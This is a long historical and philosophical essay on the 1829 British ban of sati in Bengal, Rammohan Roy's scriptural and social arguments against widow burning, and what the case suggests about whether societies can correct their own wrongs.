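# Local reformers behind abolitions credited to outside powers

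## Widow burning, the ban of 1829 and what "outside" can mean

Sati is the burning of a Hindu widow on her husband's funeral pyre. In December 1829 Lord William Bentinck, the Calcutta-based governor-general of British India, made it a crime in Bengal, and the ban has become the standard example of a foreign ruler ending a cruel custom. Indians had also been campaigning against sati, most prominently the Bengali scholar Rammohan Roy. How much of the reform came from outside depends on which part of it one considers and whom one counts as belonging to the society.

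The 1829 ban interests some philosophers as well as historians of India. These philosophers want to know whether a society can recognize and end its own serious wrongs without pressure from outside, because a future world order, perhaps one that AI helps to build and maintain, might leave no outsiders to apply it.

### The custom and the Company

The Sanskrit word *sati* first described a chaste or pure woman. Under the Laws of Manu, a Hindu law book from around 200 CE, a widow was to stay *sati* and not marry again, though a widower could. The historian Barbara Ramusack, in World History Commons' *Long Teaching Module*, traces how the word came to mean both the burning of a widow and the widow who died in it. In older British texts it is spelled "suttee". Believers held that a widow who died this way became a goddess and brought good fortune to both her birth family and her husband's. They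 marked the spot with a stone or a temple, and pilgrims came there to ask for favours.

A widow who was not burned might have to shave her head, give up her jewellery, wear plain white, eat once a day and stay away from weddings. Ramusack thinks this "cold" sati could have led some widows to choose the fire. By the 1820s there were also reports of women being forced onto the pyre or tied to it, according to the editor's introduction to Bentinck's *On Ritual Murder in India, 1829*, the minute in which the governor-general argued for a ban.

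Most Hindus never practised sati. The evidence is unusually good for a custom of the period, because after 1815 local British officials compiled yearly reports on the burnings. *The Many Faces Of Sati In The Early Nineteenth Century* (Yang, 1987) lists what they recorded: the widow's name, age and caste, her husband's caste, the date, the police district, and any remarks. Bentinck had a count of 463 burnings for the whole Presidency of Fort William, the enormous province that the British ran from Calcutta. Of these, 420 took place in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, with 287 in the Calcutta division alone. The upper provinces, further up the Ganges, had 43 among nearly twenty million people. Even if only one inhabitant in a thousand there was a Hindu woman widowed that year, which is surely too low, there would have been 20,000 new widows, of whom about one in 465 burned. Officials will have missed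 some cases, but they would have had to miss a great many for sati not to have been rare. A brigadier who answered Bentinck's inquiries had not come across any sati in 32 years in India, as the University of Nottingham's *Sati* records from Bentinck's papers.

Widow burning was concentrated in certain castes as well as certain places. *Can Religious Norms Undermine Effective Property Rights*, a study of widows' inheritance in colonial India, draws on records of 533 burnings in the Bengal Presidency in 1824. Brahmins, the priestly caste, made up 62 per cent of the widows but 5.3 per cent of the population (the study counts the Kayasthas, a caste of scribes, as Brahmins). More than a third of the widows came from other castes, and Ramusack notes that Yang found widows from outside the elite among the dead in Bihar and Bengal. Yang's finding weakens a popular explanation for Bengal's many cases,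 which is that Bengali law let a widow inherit a limited share in her husband's land and so gave his relatives a reason to want her dead. These poorer women probably had too little property to create that motive. Outside Bengal, the practice was most common among elite women in the princely states of Rajputana, in the northwest. Many Indians condemned it, including Mughal officials and Sikhs.

The East India Company governed Bengal in these years. It was a British trading company that had occupied India piece by piece over the eighteenth century and now taxed and policed the territory under the direction of the British government. The Company found sati disturbing but allowed it to avoid antagonising its Hindu subjects, and it spent years regulating the burnings before Bentinck banned them.

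European rule did not by itself lead to a ban on sati. Bentinck asked what the other European settlements near Calcutta did about it, and their policies differed. The Dutch at Chinsurah had never permitted it. The French at Chandernagore stopped burnings within the town limits, but the rite could go ahead on British ground. The Danes at Serampore had not forbidden it, and Bentinck says this was because they were following the British example.

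### Two stories about who ended it

The familiar story is that Bentinck ended widow burning. He "abolished cruel rites", wrote the historian and politician Macaulay in *Inscription on the Statue of Lord Wm. Bentinck* (1835). The bronze statue first stood in front of the Town Hall in Calcutta and has been in the gardens of the Victoria Memorial since 1921, according to Freidus and Landow in *Lord William Cavendish Bentinck (1774-1839)*. About a century after the ban, the chapter *The Practice of Suttee, or Widow-Burning, in India* attributed the end of the custom to "an act of the British government" and gave no other cause. Near the end of his minute, Bentinck himself admits to wanting his government to "have the credit" for washing out a stain on British rule.

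Roy is the hero of the rival story. In a speech to the Indian parliament, *Regarding need for strict action against disrespectful remarks on great social reformer*, Bag, the member for Roy's home district, called him the father of modern India and one of the first to speak strongly against sati. She was attacking the governing party for its lack of respect towards him. Rajnath Singh, the defence minister and a leading member of that party, tells the same story in a tribute on his website, praising Roy for fighting the practice courageously.

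Bentinck's minute fits neither version very well. He calls Roy a warm advocate of abolition but reports that Roy advised him not to do it by an open law. Roy thought the police could suppress the practice quietly by making it more and more difficult, and feared that a public ban would make Hindus suspect the British of planning to force Christianity on them next. Many Indians credit Roy with the end of sati, yet he had advised against the measure that made it a crime. Bentinck did not present the ban as a purely British act. He denied any aim of converting anyone and said he wrote as he believed "many enlightened Hindus think and feel". Hindu reformers and Christian missionaries had by then been campaigning together for years. Ramusack says Bentinck was influenced by, among other things, the support of Indians like Roy and by utilitarianism, the British philosophy of the greatest happiness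 of the greatest number. Nobody in either camp seems to have asked the widows, and the University of Nottingham remarks on how completely women's voices are missing from the records.

### Why philosophers of the long-term future care

The philosopher Williams (2015) argues that most societies, past and present, have been guilty of some serious wrong without knowing it, so ours probably is too. Williams also argues, without relying on history, that our practices could be horribly wrong in a great many ways, and that even if each one looks unlikely, the chance that at least one is real may be considerable. If this is right, it matters a great deal how quickly a society can find and correct its mistakes.

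*Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) describes how William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher who works on the long-term future, took up historians' question of whether British abolitionism came from "external" forces, such as a changing economy or new intellectual currents, or from the efforts of activists. "External" here means large impersonal causes, wherever they arise, and not foreigners. MacAskill sides with the activists and holds that the end of slavery was not inevitable. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, draws a similar lesson from an interview with Christopher Brown, the historian on whom MacAskill relies most. People questioned slavery in many civilisations, and enslaved people periodically attacked it, but a lasting and successful moral campaign against it developed only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. One case is weak evidence,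 though it does count against the idea that such campaigns arise as a matter of course.

This bears on a dispute about whether it is worth working to prevent human extinction if we are unsure whether the future will be good on balance. The future might contain far more happiness than the world does now, or far more misery. The option value argument is roughly that preventing extinction is still worthwhile because extinction is permanent, whereas a species that survives can reconsider when it knows more. If the future turns out to be bad, the species can change course or even, as MacAskill put it in 2014, let itself go extinct.

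Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, accept the logic of leaving the decision to later generations but doubt that it is worth much. They treat the decision as a choice about whether to settle space, since nearly all possible future beings would live there. Leaving that choice to our descendants only helps if they decide better than we would, which requires better values, a better grasp of what settling space would be like, or more willingness and ability to act together on moral grounds. To reject settlement altogether despite strong economic incentives, they would have to meet a fairly high standard on all three. People who met that standard would probably run a decent future anyway. Most of the expected badness comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI, which will not use the option. Their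 model gives the option a rough value of 0.07 if the value of the future lies, with 90 per cent confidence, between −0.9 and 0.9 on an arbitrary scale.

In *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an extract from a 2019 philosophy thesis, Rozendal reaches the same conclusion with a two-by-two table, which sorts future humanity by whether it can change course and whether it wants to. The option has value only when both are true, which is also when one would least expect things to have gone badly. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* collects several versions of this point. In one of them, Lukas Gloor argues that most future suffering would probably come from things accidentally passing a point of no return, and much less from people choosing badly after long thought. A reader of the essay adds that the options kept open include terrible ones.

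This seems right about the extremes. If a tyrant enjoys cruelty, it is no comfort that the tyrant could stop. The argument is less convincing about the many cases in between. Brauner and Grosse-Holz more or less assume that a future is bad because the agents in charge are bad, or at least don't care. But people of ordinary decency have continued terrible practices for centuries. Wyman-McCarthy cites Brown's finding that most eighteenth-century Britons sensed on some level that the slave trade was wrong and did nothing about it. Bengal in the 1820s had families who burned widows, learned men who defended the practice, and others who attacked it in print. A society like that does something dreadful but includes people who might stop it. If such societies often do stop, some bad futures can be corrected from within, and the option is worth more than its critics allow.

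The historical record is evidence here, and it seems to matter whether outsiders forced the change. When a society gives up an entrenched wrong although no outside power makes it do so, one can call that self-correction. A closed order, meaning a social order with no independent power outside it, would have only self-correction to rely on. If past societies gave up their worst customs mainly because someone stronger made them, such an order is in trouble, and the critics of the option value argument are right about more than the extreme cases. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay of January 2026, shows that the question is still live. It rejects the idea that any society which survives long enough will end up with good values, partly with the case of an immortal dictator over the whole world, who might find out what is right and not care, or might take care never to find out.

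Giving up a funeral rite, or even slavery, is a much smaller change than reversing a civilisation's course, let alone choosing to end it. And no historical society had a ruler who could not die. The cases therefore provide some evidence about how ordinary societies with mixed motives correct themselves, but very little about the dictator.

### The parts of a reform

A reform needs several things, which can come from different places, so asking whether outsiders forced it is too coarse for most real cases. It helps to separate five needs.

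| Component | What it is | Coming from inside | Coming from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | The argument that the practice is wrong | Roy's reading of Hindu scripture as not requiring sati | Utilitarian philosophy, which reached Bengal from Britain |
| Advocates | The people who campaign | Hindu reformers in Bengal | British missionaries in Bengal |
| Authority | The body that enacts the change | Parliament ending Britain's own slave trade in 1807 | The Company's governor-general banning sati |
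| Pressure | Whatever makes it costly for the authority to do nothing | British petitions and the boycott of slave-grown sugar | The British Navy acting against other nations' slave trading |
| Compliance | The change in what people do | Families that no longer want the widow to burn | Families that hold back for fear of a Company magistrate |

Three of these are fairly obvious. Someone has to think of the objection, someone has to keep raising it, and, if the reform is a law, someone has to pass it. The other two are easier to forget. Authorities rarely act on an argument alone, so pressure needs its own row. In Britain, this pressure came from the public. Wyman-McCarthy describes large numbers of petitions to Parliament and a sugar boycott that united people of different churches and classes. Pressure on the Company came largely from evangelical groups in Britain, while orthodox Hindus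 in Calcutta opposed abolition in a petition with 800 names.

Ramusack writes that the ban proved difficult to enforce and that burnings went on into the 1830s. Cremation usually took place within 24 hours of death, and British officials were few and far apart, so a burning was likely to be over by the time one of them heard of it. Bentinck had expected people to evade the ban by bribing the police, and consoled himself that the bribe would work as a sort of fine. A government in that position depends heavily on what relatives, priests and neighbours do when no officer is around, so even a law that came entirely from outside could need a good deal of local help.

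The ban of 1829 was mixed across the five elements in the table. The idea and the advocates came from both sides, while the authority was British. The pressure for a ban came mostly from Britain, though Roy's party added to it. Compliance depended partly on the magistrates and partly on Hindu families. Calling the ban "external" because the authority was British ignores most of this, as does calling it "internal" because of Roy. Even when one of the five elements came from abroad, the claim that nobody at home could have supplied it needs separate evidence.

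### Where the line runs

Even a single component can count as inside or outside, depending on where one draws the boundary. The authority behind the ban looks like the easiest case. If the boundary is drawn around Bengal, or around its Hindus, Bentinck is an outsider with an army. He more or less says so himself. He argues that indirect methods might have made sense while the British still had powerful neighbours, but "now that we are supreme" he favours an open prohibition that rests on its moral goodness and on the power to enforce it.

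If "outside" means outside the British Empire, Bentinck was not an outsider but a provincial official. The Company had ruled Bengal for more than sixty years and took its direction from the government in London. Bentinck describes his administration as "a branch of the general administration of the Empire" and wants it to follow the example of the government at home. Hindus who opposed the ban later appealed to the Privy Council in London, the empire's highest court, as other colonial subjects of the Crown might have done. On this view, the empire ended a cruel custom in one of its own provinces without being forced to by anyone outside it.

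British abolition, the usual example of a homegrown reform, can also look like an inside or an outside reform depending on the viewpoint. For people in Britain it was entirely domestic, achieved through their own Parliament, petitions and sugar boycotts. But the slavery was in the Caribbean. Eighteenth-century Britons spoke of the colonies as "beyond the line", a place where looser moral standards applied. To a planter in Jamaica, the act of 1833 that abolished slavery came from a legislature across an ocean, in which he had no vote. The enslaved people whose resistance helped bring it about were insiders in Jamaica, but they had no vote in Britain either.

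Length of rule does not settle who counts as an outsider either. The Mughals had ruled much of India for generations before the Company came, and their officials disapproved of sati. Yet when Roy explained to Bentinck how Hindus would take a ban, he said they would compare the English with the "Muhammadan conquerors" before them. On that view, centuries of residence had not made a Muslim ruler an insider. Individuals can be classed as outsiders too. In November 2025 Inder Singh Parmar, the higher education minister of the state of Madhya Pradesh, called Roy a "British agent" who had acted on British directions. He then apologised for a slip of the tongue, as NDTV's *Madhya Pradesh Education Minister "Regrets" Calling Ram Mohan Roy A "British Agent"* reports. If Parmar's original claim were true, the best-known local reformer in the story would count as an outsider, and much of the case for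 calling the abolition "internal" would be lost.

For most purposes, it is sensible to draw the line between inside and outside around the society in which the practice is rooted. An outside power is then a state, company or organisation that does not belong to that society and can reward, punish or rule it. By that standard, the authority behind the ban of 1829 was external. If the line were drawn around humanity as a whole, every reform in history would count as self-correction, including the British ban and the Navy's patrols, because humanity has never had an outside power to correct it.

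The wider meaning of "outside" is still useful. Bentinck could act because he had the power to overrule the families who burned widows and because he did not share their belief in the rite. Neither required him to be a foreigner. A world with a single government would have no foreigners, but some people could still have the power to stop a practice and no stake in keeping it, unless whoever built that government had made sure that everyone with power wanted the same things.

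## Rammohan Roy's case against widow burning and where it came from

Rammohan Roy published his first tract against sati in Bengali in 1818, eleven years before Bentinck's ban, and a second in 1820. Both are dialogues between an Advocate of widow burning and an Opponent, who speaks for Roy. The Opponent argues mostly from Hindu scripture, which suggests that the idea for reform came from inside Hindu society, but Roy had also worked for the East India Company and knew that British officials would read his work.

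According to Sarkar (2012), in *Something like rights*, Roy wrote the first dialogue to answer a petition in which orthodox Hindus had asked the government to lift all restrictions on widow burning. He wrote the second to answer an 1819 tract by Kashinath Tarkabagish, an orthodox pandit (a scholar of Sanskrit and sacred law). Because Roy was now answering a real opponent, the Advocate in this 1820 dialogue argues much more forcefully.

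### Manu against the other lawgivers

The Advocate begins by citing Angira, an ancient sage who promises that a widow who burns with her husband will live with him in heaven for thirty-five million years and wipe out the sins of her father's, her mother's and her husband's families. In *Translation of Several Principal Books, Passages, and Texts of the Veds*, a London collection of his English versions, Roy has the Opponent accept these passages as sacred law and then appeal to a higher authority.

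That authority is Manu, the mythical author of the Laws of Manu. He tells a widow to live on flowers, roots and fruit and avoid every sensual pleasure until she dies. Roy quotes a line from the Vedas, the most sacred Hindu scriptures, that "whatever Munoo has said is wholesome", and a rule of the lawgiver Brihaspati against following any law contrary to Manu's. By these rules, Manu overrides Angira where the two conflict.

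Manu never mentions sati, so it is less obvious whether his instructions conflict with Angira's. The Advocate points out that Manu prescribes certain daily prayers without mentioning calling on the god Hari, yet everyone accepts another sage's instruction to do that too. The Advocate suggests that sati may be a similar addition. The Opponent replies that a person can say the prayers at one hour and call on Hari at another, but a widow can't both spend her life as an ascetic and burn on her husband's pyre. Angira also calls the pyre the only course for a virtuous woman, which rules out the ascetic life Manu prescribes.

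Kashinath answered that Brihaspati's rule has "whatever law" in the singular, so several lawgivers together can overrule Manu even though one can't. Roy replied that by the same reasoning, two men who beat up a Brahmin together would be innocent, because the text that threatens hell for striking a Brahmin also refers to one person. Kashinath also cited a rule that the majority prevails when authorities disagree. Roy thought this applied only to authorities of equal rank, so even a hundred lawgivers could not override the Veda.

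Roy had more trouble with other texts. The lawgiver Vishnu says that a widow should become an ascetic or ascend the pyre, and Roy could only point out that asceticism comes first in the sentence. A Vedic verse also asks the fire to receive women with butter on their bodies. In 1818 Roy treated it as a concession to people ruled by desire. By 1830 he doubted that it was genuine and passed on an interpretation in which the women are constellations and the butter is the Milky Way.

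Sarkar calls Roy's readings of scripture "somewhat strained and overstretched" and says he took Manu's silence for disapproval. The criticism is fair for his arguments about the constellations and the word order. But he had more than silence to rely on in Manu, who gave widows an instruction they could follow only by staying alive. A defender of the rite could still answer that Manu was laying down rules only for widows who chose to live. Roy had shown that a widow was free to live, but this did not prove that burning was forbidden.

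### A temporary heaven

In his other scriptural argument, Roy accepts Angira's promises but says that they aren't worth much. He relies on the Upanishads, the philosophical part of the Vedas, and on the Bhagavad Gita, a dialogue on duty and devotion that Hindus of every school revered. Both distinguish rites that people perform for a reward from acts they do without wanting one. Rites performed for a reward can earn a stay in heaven, but even after millions of years that stay ends and the soul is reborn on earth. Devotion without desire leads to release from rebirth. Before a widow went to the pyre, she had to recite the *sankalpa*, a declaration of purpose, in which she said that she sought heaven. By her own declaration, then, she was giving up a life that might bring her final release for a temporary pleasure.

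This alarms the Advocate, because if the promises of heaven are second-rate, the scriptures that contain them seem to be a trick. The Opponent explains that people full of desire would ignore scripture if it offered them nothing they wanted, "like elephants unguided by the hook". Lower rewards keep such people in order until they can learn to want something better.

Kashinath conceded that acts without desire were superior, but he thought women too ruled by their passions to perform them. He argued that a widow whom reformers dissuaded from burning might also fail as an ascetic, and so lose both heaven and release. Roy replied that men have passions as well, that both sexes can learn to master them, and that in the Gita the god Krishna promises women the highest exaltation. He also made fun of the promise that a widow's burning would save three lines of ancestors. If such promises are taken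 literally, he pointed out, a worshipper can carry thirty million lines to heaven by offering Shiva a single ripe plantain, which makes the burning unnecessary.

This is probably the best of his arguments from scripture, because his opponents honoured the Gita as much as he did and Kashinath had already accepted the main premise. But Roy only ranks the two choices. The one he ranks higher is still hard on widows, a lifetime of fasting and self-denial, and remarriage does not come up as an option.

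### Ropes and bamboo poles

Unlike these arguments, Roy's attack on how Bengalis carried out the rite gave magistrates a reason to interfere with a widow who preferred the lesser good. The texts in favour of sati describe a woman who walks willingly into a fire already burning. In Bengal, Roy wrote, her relatives first tied her to the corpse, then heaped so much wood on her that she could not get up, and pressed her down with bamboo poles when they lit the pile. No lawgiver had authorised any of this, and Roy called it "deliberate female murder".

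One of the Advocate's excuses is that a widow who backs out after her declaration commits a sin and disgraces her family. Roy answers that the same law codes let her atone by doing penance or giving away the value of a cow. The Advocate then claims that people tie widows down all over Hindustan, and Roy replies that they do it only in Bengal and began only recently.

In any case, Roy did not think custom could excuse murder. He pointed out that bands in the hills and forests lived by robbery and Rajputs in one part of northern India killed their infant daughters, yet no pandit defended either practice as customary. He added the example of two neighbouring towns, one devoted to Shiva and the other to Vishnu, whose people habitually insulted each other's god, a custom Kashinath was unlikely to consider innocent.

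In the second dialogue, Kashinath argued that people call a village burnt when only part of it has burned, so a pyre can count as flaming when only part of it is alight. As Roy reports it, he also allowed the fire to be some distance away, connected to the pile by a piece of grass or rope. Roy replied that nobody enters a house by touching a rope tied to it, and that Kashinath would need "a new dictionary". Kashinath said the ropes around the widow were there to stop parts of her body from falling out of the fire unburnt. Roy asked whether they were iron chains, because an ordinary rope would burn through before she was dead.

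Kashinath claimed that Roy objected only to the ropes. Roy called this a gross misrepresentation and said he had always tried to dissuade widows from burning at all. He had good reason to be firm, because if the ropes had been the whole problem, families could have left them off and continued the burnings.

Kashinath did not offer to leave the ropes off, and Sarkar thinks he lost the argument because of this. British officials in Bengal gave written scripture priority over custom when the two conflicted. Kashinath admitted that the ropes were customary, which let Roy reclassify the whole practice from part of the religion that the government had promised to respect to a superstition that it felt free to suppress. In her view, this made Roy's case foolproof to colonial minds.

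### The defence of women

Near the end of the second dialogue, the Advocate gives what he calls the real reason for burning widows. He says that women have weak understanding, lack resolution and virtuous knowledge, can't be trusted, and are slaves to their passions. Since a widow can't marry again, she may disgrace her relatives. He says families therefore teach girls from an early age to look forward to the pyre, and tie widows down in case they try to escape. Roy wrote this confession for his opponent, so it is not evidence of what every defender of sati privately thought. But he did not invent the low opinion of women. Sarkar reports that Kashinath believed women were biologically unfit to receive knowledge.

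Roy answers the charges one at a time. To the charge that women lack understanding, he replies, "when did you ever afford them a fair opportunity of exhibiting their natural capacity?" He argues that men who keep women uneducated are in no position to call them stupid. He names several learned women, among them Maitreyi, who in one of the Upanishads masters the most difficult divine knowledge her husband can teach. To the charge that women lack resolution, he replies that widows offer to burn in a country where "the name of death makes the male shudder". Oddly, he is using the rite he attacks as evidence of women's courage.

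As for trust, he suggests counting the women in each village whom men have deceived and the men whom women have betrayed. He expects about ten deceived women for each betrayed man. Men can hide this, he says, because they can read and write and run public affairs. On passion, he observes that a man may marry ten wives, while a woman marries one husband and is ready to follow him into the fire or live as an ascetic.

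Roy's answer on virtue turns into a description of married life. Some Kulin Brahmins, a high-ranking group, married ten or fifteen women for money and never saw most of them again after the wedding. A wife who did live with her husband got up early to clean the house, cooked "night and day" for all his relatives, ate whatever the men had left and took insults for the smallest mistake. If she ran away, her husband could usually get the magistrates to return her, and he might then torment or even kill her. Roy ends by lamenting that men see all this and feel no compassion. He cites hardly any scripture in these pages. Sarkar regards them as the start of a new kind of writing about Hindu women, which critics of their treatment took up again from the 1860s.

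A shorter passage at the end of the first dialogue more directly addresses whether a society can notice its own wrongs. The Advocate protests that Hindus can't be heartless because they are known for their hospitality. The Opponent agrees that they are kind in other matters, but says that people who have watched widows burn since childhood acquire "habits of insensibility". He compares them to worshippers of certain goddesses, who have seen goats and buffaloes killed since infancy and feel no pity for them, while the followers of Vishnu do. On this account, people who are otherwise kind can fail to see a cruelty they grew up with. Only someone raised differently sees it, though in Roy's example that person is another Hindu.

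### Property and polygamy

In 1822 Roy published an essay on women's rights of inheritance that gave burning an economic cause as well as a religious one. He argued that widows went to the pyre partly because they had seen how other widows of their class lived. The ancient lawgivers had awarded a widow a share of her husband's estate equal to a son's. Later Bengali jurists, including the author of the Dayabhaga, the standard work on inheritance in Bengal, had reduced this share. A widow with one son got nothing, and a widow with several got nothing while they kept the estate undivided. Stepmothers did even worse. A woman who had run the household could become dependent on her daughters-in-law as soon as her husband died.

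Roy estimated that Bengal had almost ten times as many such suicides as any other British province. He blamed polygamy and the failure to provide for women. Ancient law allowed a man a second wife only on certain grounds, such as the first wife's drinking or incurable illness, and Roy thought magistrates could have enforced this by making husbands apply for permission. Madhav Singh, the raja of Tirhut and a Brahmin himself, had already limited the Brahmins on his estate to four wives each.

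The one modern attempt to measure the effect of inheritance law on widow burning seems to count against Roy's argument. *Can Religious Norms Undermine Effective Property Rights* compares districts under the Dayabhaga, which gave widows a claim on joint family property, with districts under a rival school of law that did not. Between 1815 and 1821 the Dayabhaga districts averaged 153 burnings each and the others 25. After adjusting for other differences, the study still attributes at least 115 extra burnings per district to the widows' claim. Bengal was unusual in many ways, so the exact figure is open to some doubt.

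Roy attributed widow burning to widows' lack of property, while the study attributes it to the little property they had. Both could be right, because a widow's claim to property might be too weak to support her and still be a nuisance to the other heirs. In that case, the larger shares Roy admired in the old law could have put some widows in more danger unless someone also protected them from their relatives.

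### Getting the case into print

Roy wrote for Bengalis first. By the end of November 1818, the first dialogue had been circulating for several weeks in the areas where burnings were most common. He then published an English translation, hoping to change the views of "some European Gentlemen". He dedicated the English version of the second dialogue to the Marchioness of Hastings, the governor-general's wife. An English abstract of the arguments followed in 1830, and the London collection came out in 1832, while he was in England.

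The abstract is better organised than the dialogues. Roy answers no to three questions: whether Hinduism commands sati, whether it prefers sati to chaste widowhood, and whether anyone has ever performed the rite as its texts prescribe. He also accuses some defenders of sati of forging scripture and, to his credit, mentions reports that people on his own side had done the same.

In December 1821 Roy started a Bengali weekly, *Sambad Kaumudi*, which regularly attacked sati. The paper's troubles show how little support he had. Its nominal publisher, Bhabani Charan Bandyopadhyay, thought Roy too radical and left after a few months to start a rival paper, which became the voice of the orthodox party. *Sambad Kaumudi* stopped in October 1822 for lack of subscribers, though Roy's associates got a licence to revive it the following year. An English newspaper in Calcutta attributed the failure mainly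 to the offence *Sambad Kaumudi* had caused by opposing customs such as widow burning.

Sarkar describes the quarrel over sati as the first public debate in Indian history, because it coincided with the arrival of newspapers, pamphlets and mass petitions. Roy improved the punctuation of Bengali prose while writing the second dialogue, which made his argument easier for ordinary readers to follow. The printing press came to Bengal from Europe, but both sides used it. Radhakanta Deb, a rich landlord who was modern and cosmopolitan in many respects, led the defence of sati with the same methods as the reformers.

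### Indian critics before Roy

Roy was not the first Indian to object to widow burning. The Mughal emperor Akbar, a Muslim who died in 1605, called it "a strange commentary on the magnanimity of men" that they should seek their own salvation through their wives' self-sacrifice. *Can Religious Norms* quotes the remark and adds that the Mughals required a widow to ask for permission to burn, hoping that bureaucracy would put her off.

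Earlier Hindu jurists had also made much of Roy's case. The Mitakshara, a legal commentary from around 1200, says that burning was for a widow who did not want final release and would settle for a small and perishable reward. In the sixteenth century the Bengali jurist Raghunandan read Angira's claim that a widow had no other course as "exaggerated praise", and warned learned men against persuading the ignorant to perform rites for reward. Roy quotes both, and his argument about the temporary heaven is largely theirs. Neither jurist was an abolitionist, and Sarkar credits Raghunandan with opening the rite to all castes.

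Roy's closest predecessor was a contemporary, the pandit Mrityunjay Vidyalankar. Murshid, in *Mrityunjay Vidyalankar*, says that Vidyalankar wrote against sati before Roy did, and that Roy's first pamphlet relied on the same scriptural authority. Sarkar describes a narrower ruling, made in 1817, a year before the pamphlet, that a widow who had made her declaration could still change her mind. Sarkar says that Vidyalankar was chief pandit of the Company's highest criminal court, while Murshid says that he served the chief justice of the Supreme Court, a separate British court in Calcutta. Neither quotes the opinion, so they may not mean the same document. It seems safe to say that a respected pandit had publicly questioned at least part of the practice by 1817, but it is less certain that he had called for an end to it.

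Murshid describes Mrityunjay as socially conservative. If that is right, a Hindu scholar did not have to be a Western-style liberal to criticize sati. But Mrityunjay had taught for fifteen years at the college where the Company trained its officials, and he then worked for a British court. He knew the scriptures without British help, though the British may well have given him the occasion to apply them to sati.

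### What Roy took from abroad

Roy's followers tell a story that gives him a personal motive. When his elder brother Jagmohan died, around 1811, the widow is supposed to have burned herself, and Roy to have vowed to fight the custom. Sophia Dobson Collet's *Life and Letters of Raja Rammohun Roy* includes both the burning and the vow. Collet was an Englishwoman who had seen Roy in a London chapel when she was about ten and remained devoted to him for life. She died before finishing the book, and her family had it privately printed in 1900, almost ninety years after the supposed burning. Neither of Roy's dialogues mentions a sister-in-law. A death in the family may well have affected him, but the vow sounds like something admirers would add later, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

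His education is a better-documented source of his argument. He knew Sanskrit well enough to win a prize from Radhakanta Deb, his chief opponent. He was translating the Upanishads in the years just before the first dialogue, which quotes two of them. By then he held that the Vedas direct people to one God and leave external rites to "persons of mean capacity". His case against sati as a rite for reward applied this theology.

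Roy's theology had mixed origins. His first book, *Tuhfat-ul-Muwahhidin* ("A Gift to Monotheists"), appeared in about 1803 in Persian with an Arabic preface. In it he argued that belief in one God is common to humanity, that the rites and miracles of particular religions are not, and that people mistake what they grew up with for the truth. He later made a similar point about people who had watched widows burn since childhood. Persian and Arabic learning may therefore have helped him to look at Hindu practice with detachment and to prefer the scriptures that rank devotion above ritual. Whether to call this learning foreign is debatable, since Persian had been a language of government in Bengal for centuries.

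Christian influence is harder to find in the tracts. Roy wrote the first dialogue before he published *The Precepts of Jesus*, a selection of moral teachings from the Gospels, in 1820 and joined a committee of Unitarians, Christians who reject the Trinity, in 1821. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media notes that the weekly meetings of the Brahmo Samaj, the reform society he helped to found in 1828, followed the pattern of Protestant services. This is a clear borrowing, but it dates from the later 1820s. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian philosopher, admired Roy and got to know him in London in the 1830s. Roy could have read Bentham earlier, but the dialogues contain no utilitarian arguments.

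British law and politics had more influence on the inheritance essay. In a long footnote, Roy describes an ancient India in which Brahmins made the laws and a separate class of warriors carried them out, and he credits this division with centuries of peace. In his account, tyranny followed when the rulers gained control of the lawmakers. This looks very much like European separation-of-powers theory projected onto the Indian past.

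Roy had Hindu authority for his claim that anyone who lets a murder happen shares the guilt, though it sounds like an argument from a British courtroom. Kashinath had quoted the lawgiver Apastamba, who threatens hell to anyone who permits a forbidden act, and Roy used the same text against him. Roy's point that women's abilities were untested resembles what English radicals had written in the 1790s, but it is also an obvious reply to people who won't teach girls to read, and his examples come from Sanskrit tradition.

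Roy's arguments from Manu, from the low value of heavenly reward and from the ropes used to tie widows down needed no foreign source. Hindu jurists had made some of them centuries earlier, and any good Sanskrit scholar could have put together the rest. His argument from national shame did depend on foreigners, because it assumed that other nations were watching and that their opinion mattered. In 1818 he described sati as a disgrace to the country, and in 1830 he gave thanks that the ban had rescued Indians from the contempt and pity of "all civilized nations".

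*Raja Ram Mohun Roy* reprints Collet's description of Roy as a "genuine outgrowth of the old Hindu stock" in soil "watered by new influences". The image fits his scriptural arguments better than it fits Roy himself, who had Persian and Arabic learning before he had much English and moved easily among all three. It also leaves out his audience. The Company had promised to respect Hindu religion and asked pandits what that religion required, so arguments from scripture were the most likely to persuade it. Sarkar thinks reformers had no other way to persuade such a government. Roy would have needed scripture to convince pious Bengalis anyway, and he addressed them first. But the most Hindu parts of his case were also what foreign rulers most wanted to hear.

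### The cost of relying on Manu

Roy's reliance on scripture also caused difficulties for the next generation of reformers, who wanted the law to let widows remarry. He had built his case on the supremacy of Manu, who praises chaste widowhood because he opposes remarriage. Sarkar says the later reformers found Manu's authority "a great burden". In The Wire's *How Cultural Nationalism and Women's Rights Locked Horns in the 19th Century*, she writes more bluntly that Roy "created great problems" for them.

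Roy made it harder to set Manu aside by insisting that no number of other lawgivers could overrule Manu. The campaigners for widow remarriage needed another lawgiver to do exactly that. But Roy cannot fairly be blamed for Manu's prestige, since Kashinath also acknowledged Manu's authority and only tried to outnumber him with other lawgivers. Roy also had arguments that did not depend on Manu. His pages on women's abilities and daily misery are as strong a case against forcing a girl to spend her life in mourning as against burning her. Sarkar believes those pages had the longer influence but doubts they could have persuaded the colonial government on their own.

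## How the East India Company moved from regulating widow burning to banning it

When Roy published his first tract in 1818, the East India Company had been putting off a decision about widow burning for almost thirty years. In 1789 the Collector of Shahabad, the chief British revenue officer in a district of Bihar, stopped a burning by force and reported it to Calcutta. The government of Lord Cornwallis, the governor-general, told him he could use private persuasion in future but not his official powers. It reasoned, in a passage Abbasi quotes in *Empire on Fire*, that a public ban would probably make Hindus revere the rite more.

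The Company had decided in 1772 to judge Hindus by Hindu law in family matters, and it employed pandits in its courts to tell British judges what that law was. Its policy on sati therefore came to depend on what these scholars found in Sanskrit texts.

### Lawful and unlawful burnings

In 1805 an official at Gaya, also in Bihar, stopped the burning of an intoxicated twelve-year-old girl and asked for instructions. The government said it had "an indispensable duty" to find out whether the custom could be abolished, and put the question to the Nizamat Adalat, the Company's highest criminal court in Bengal. The court's pandit answered that a burning had to be voluntary. In June the judges reported that Hindus of all castes in most of the Company's provinces were too attached to the custom for an immediate ban, and the Company took no further action for seven years.

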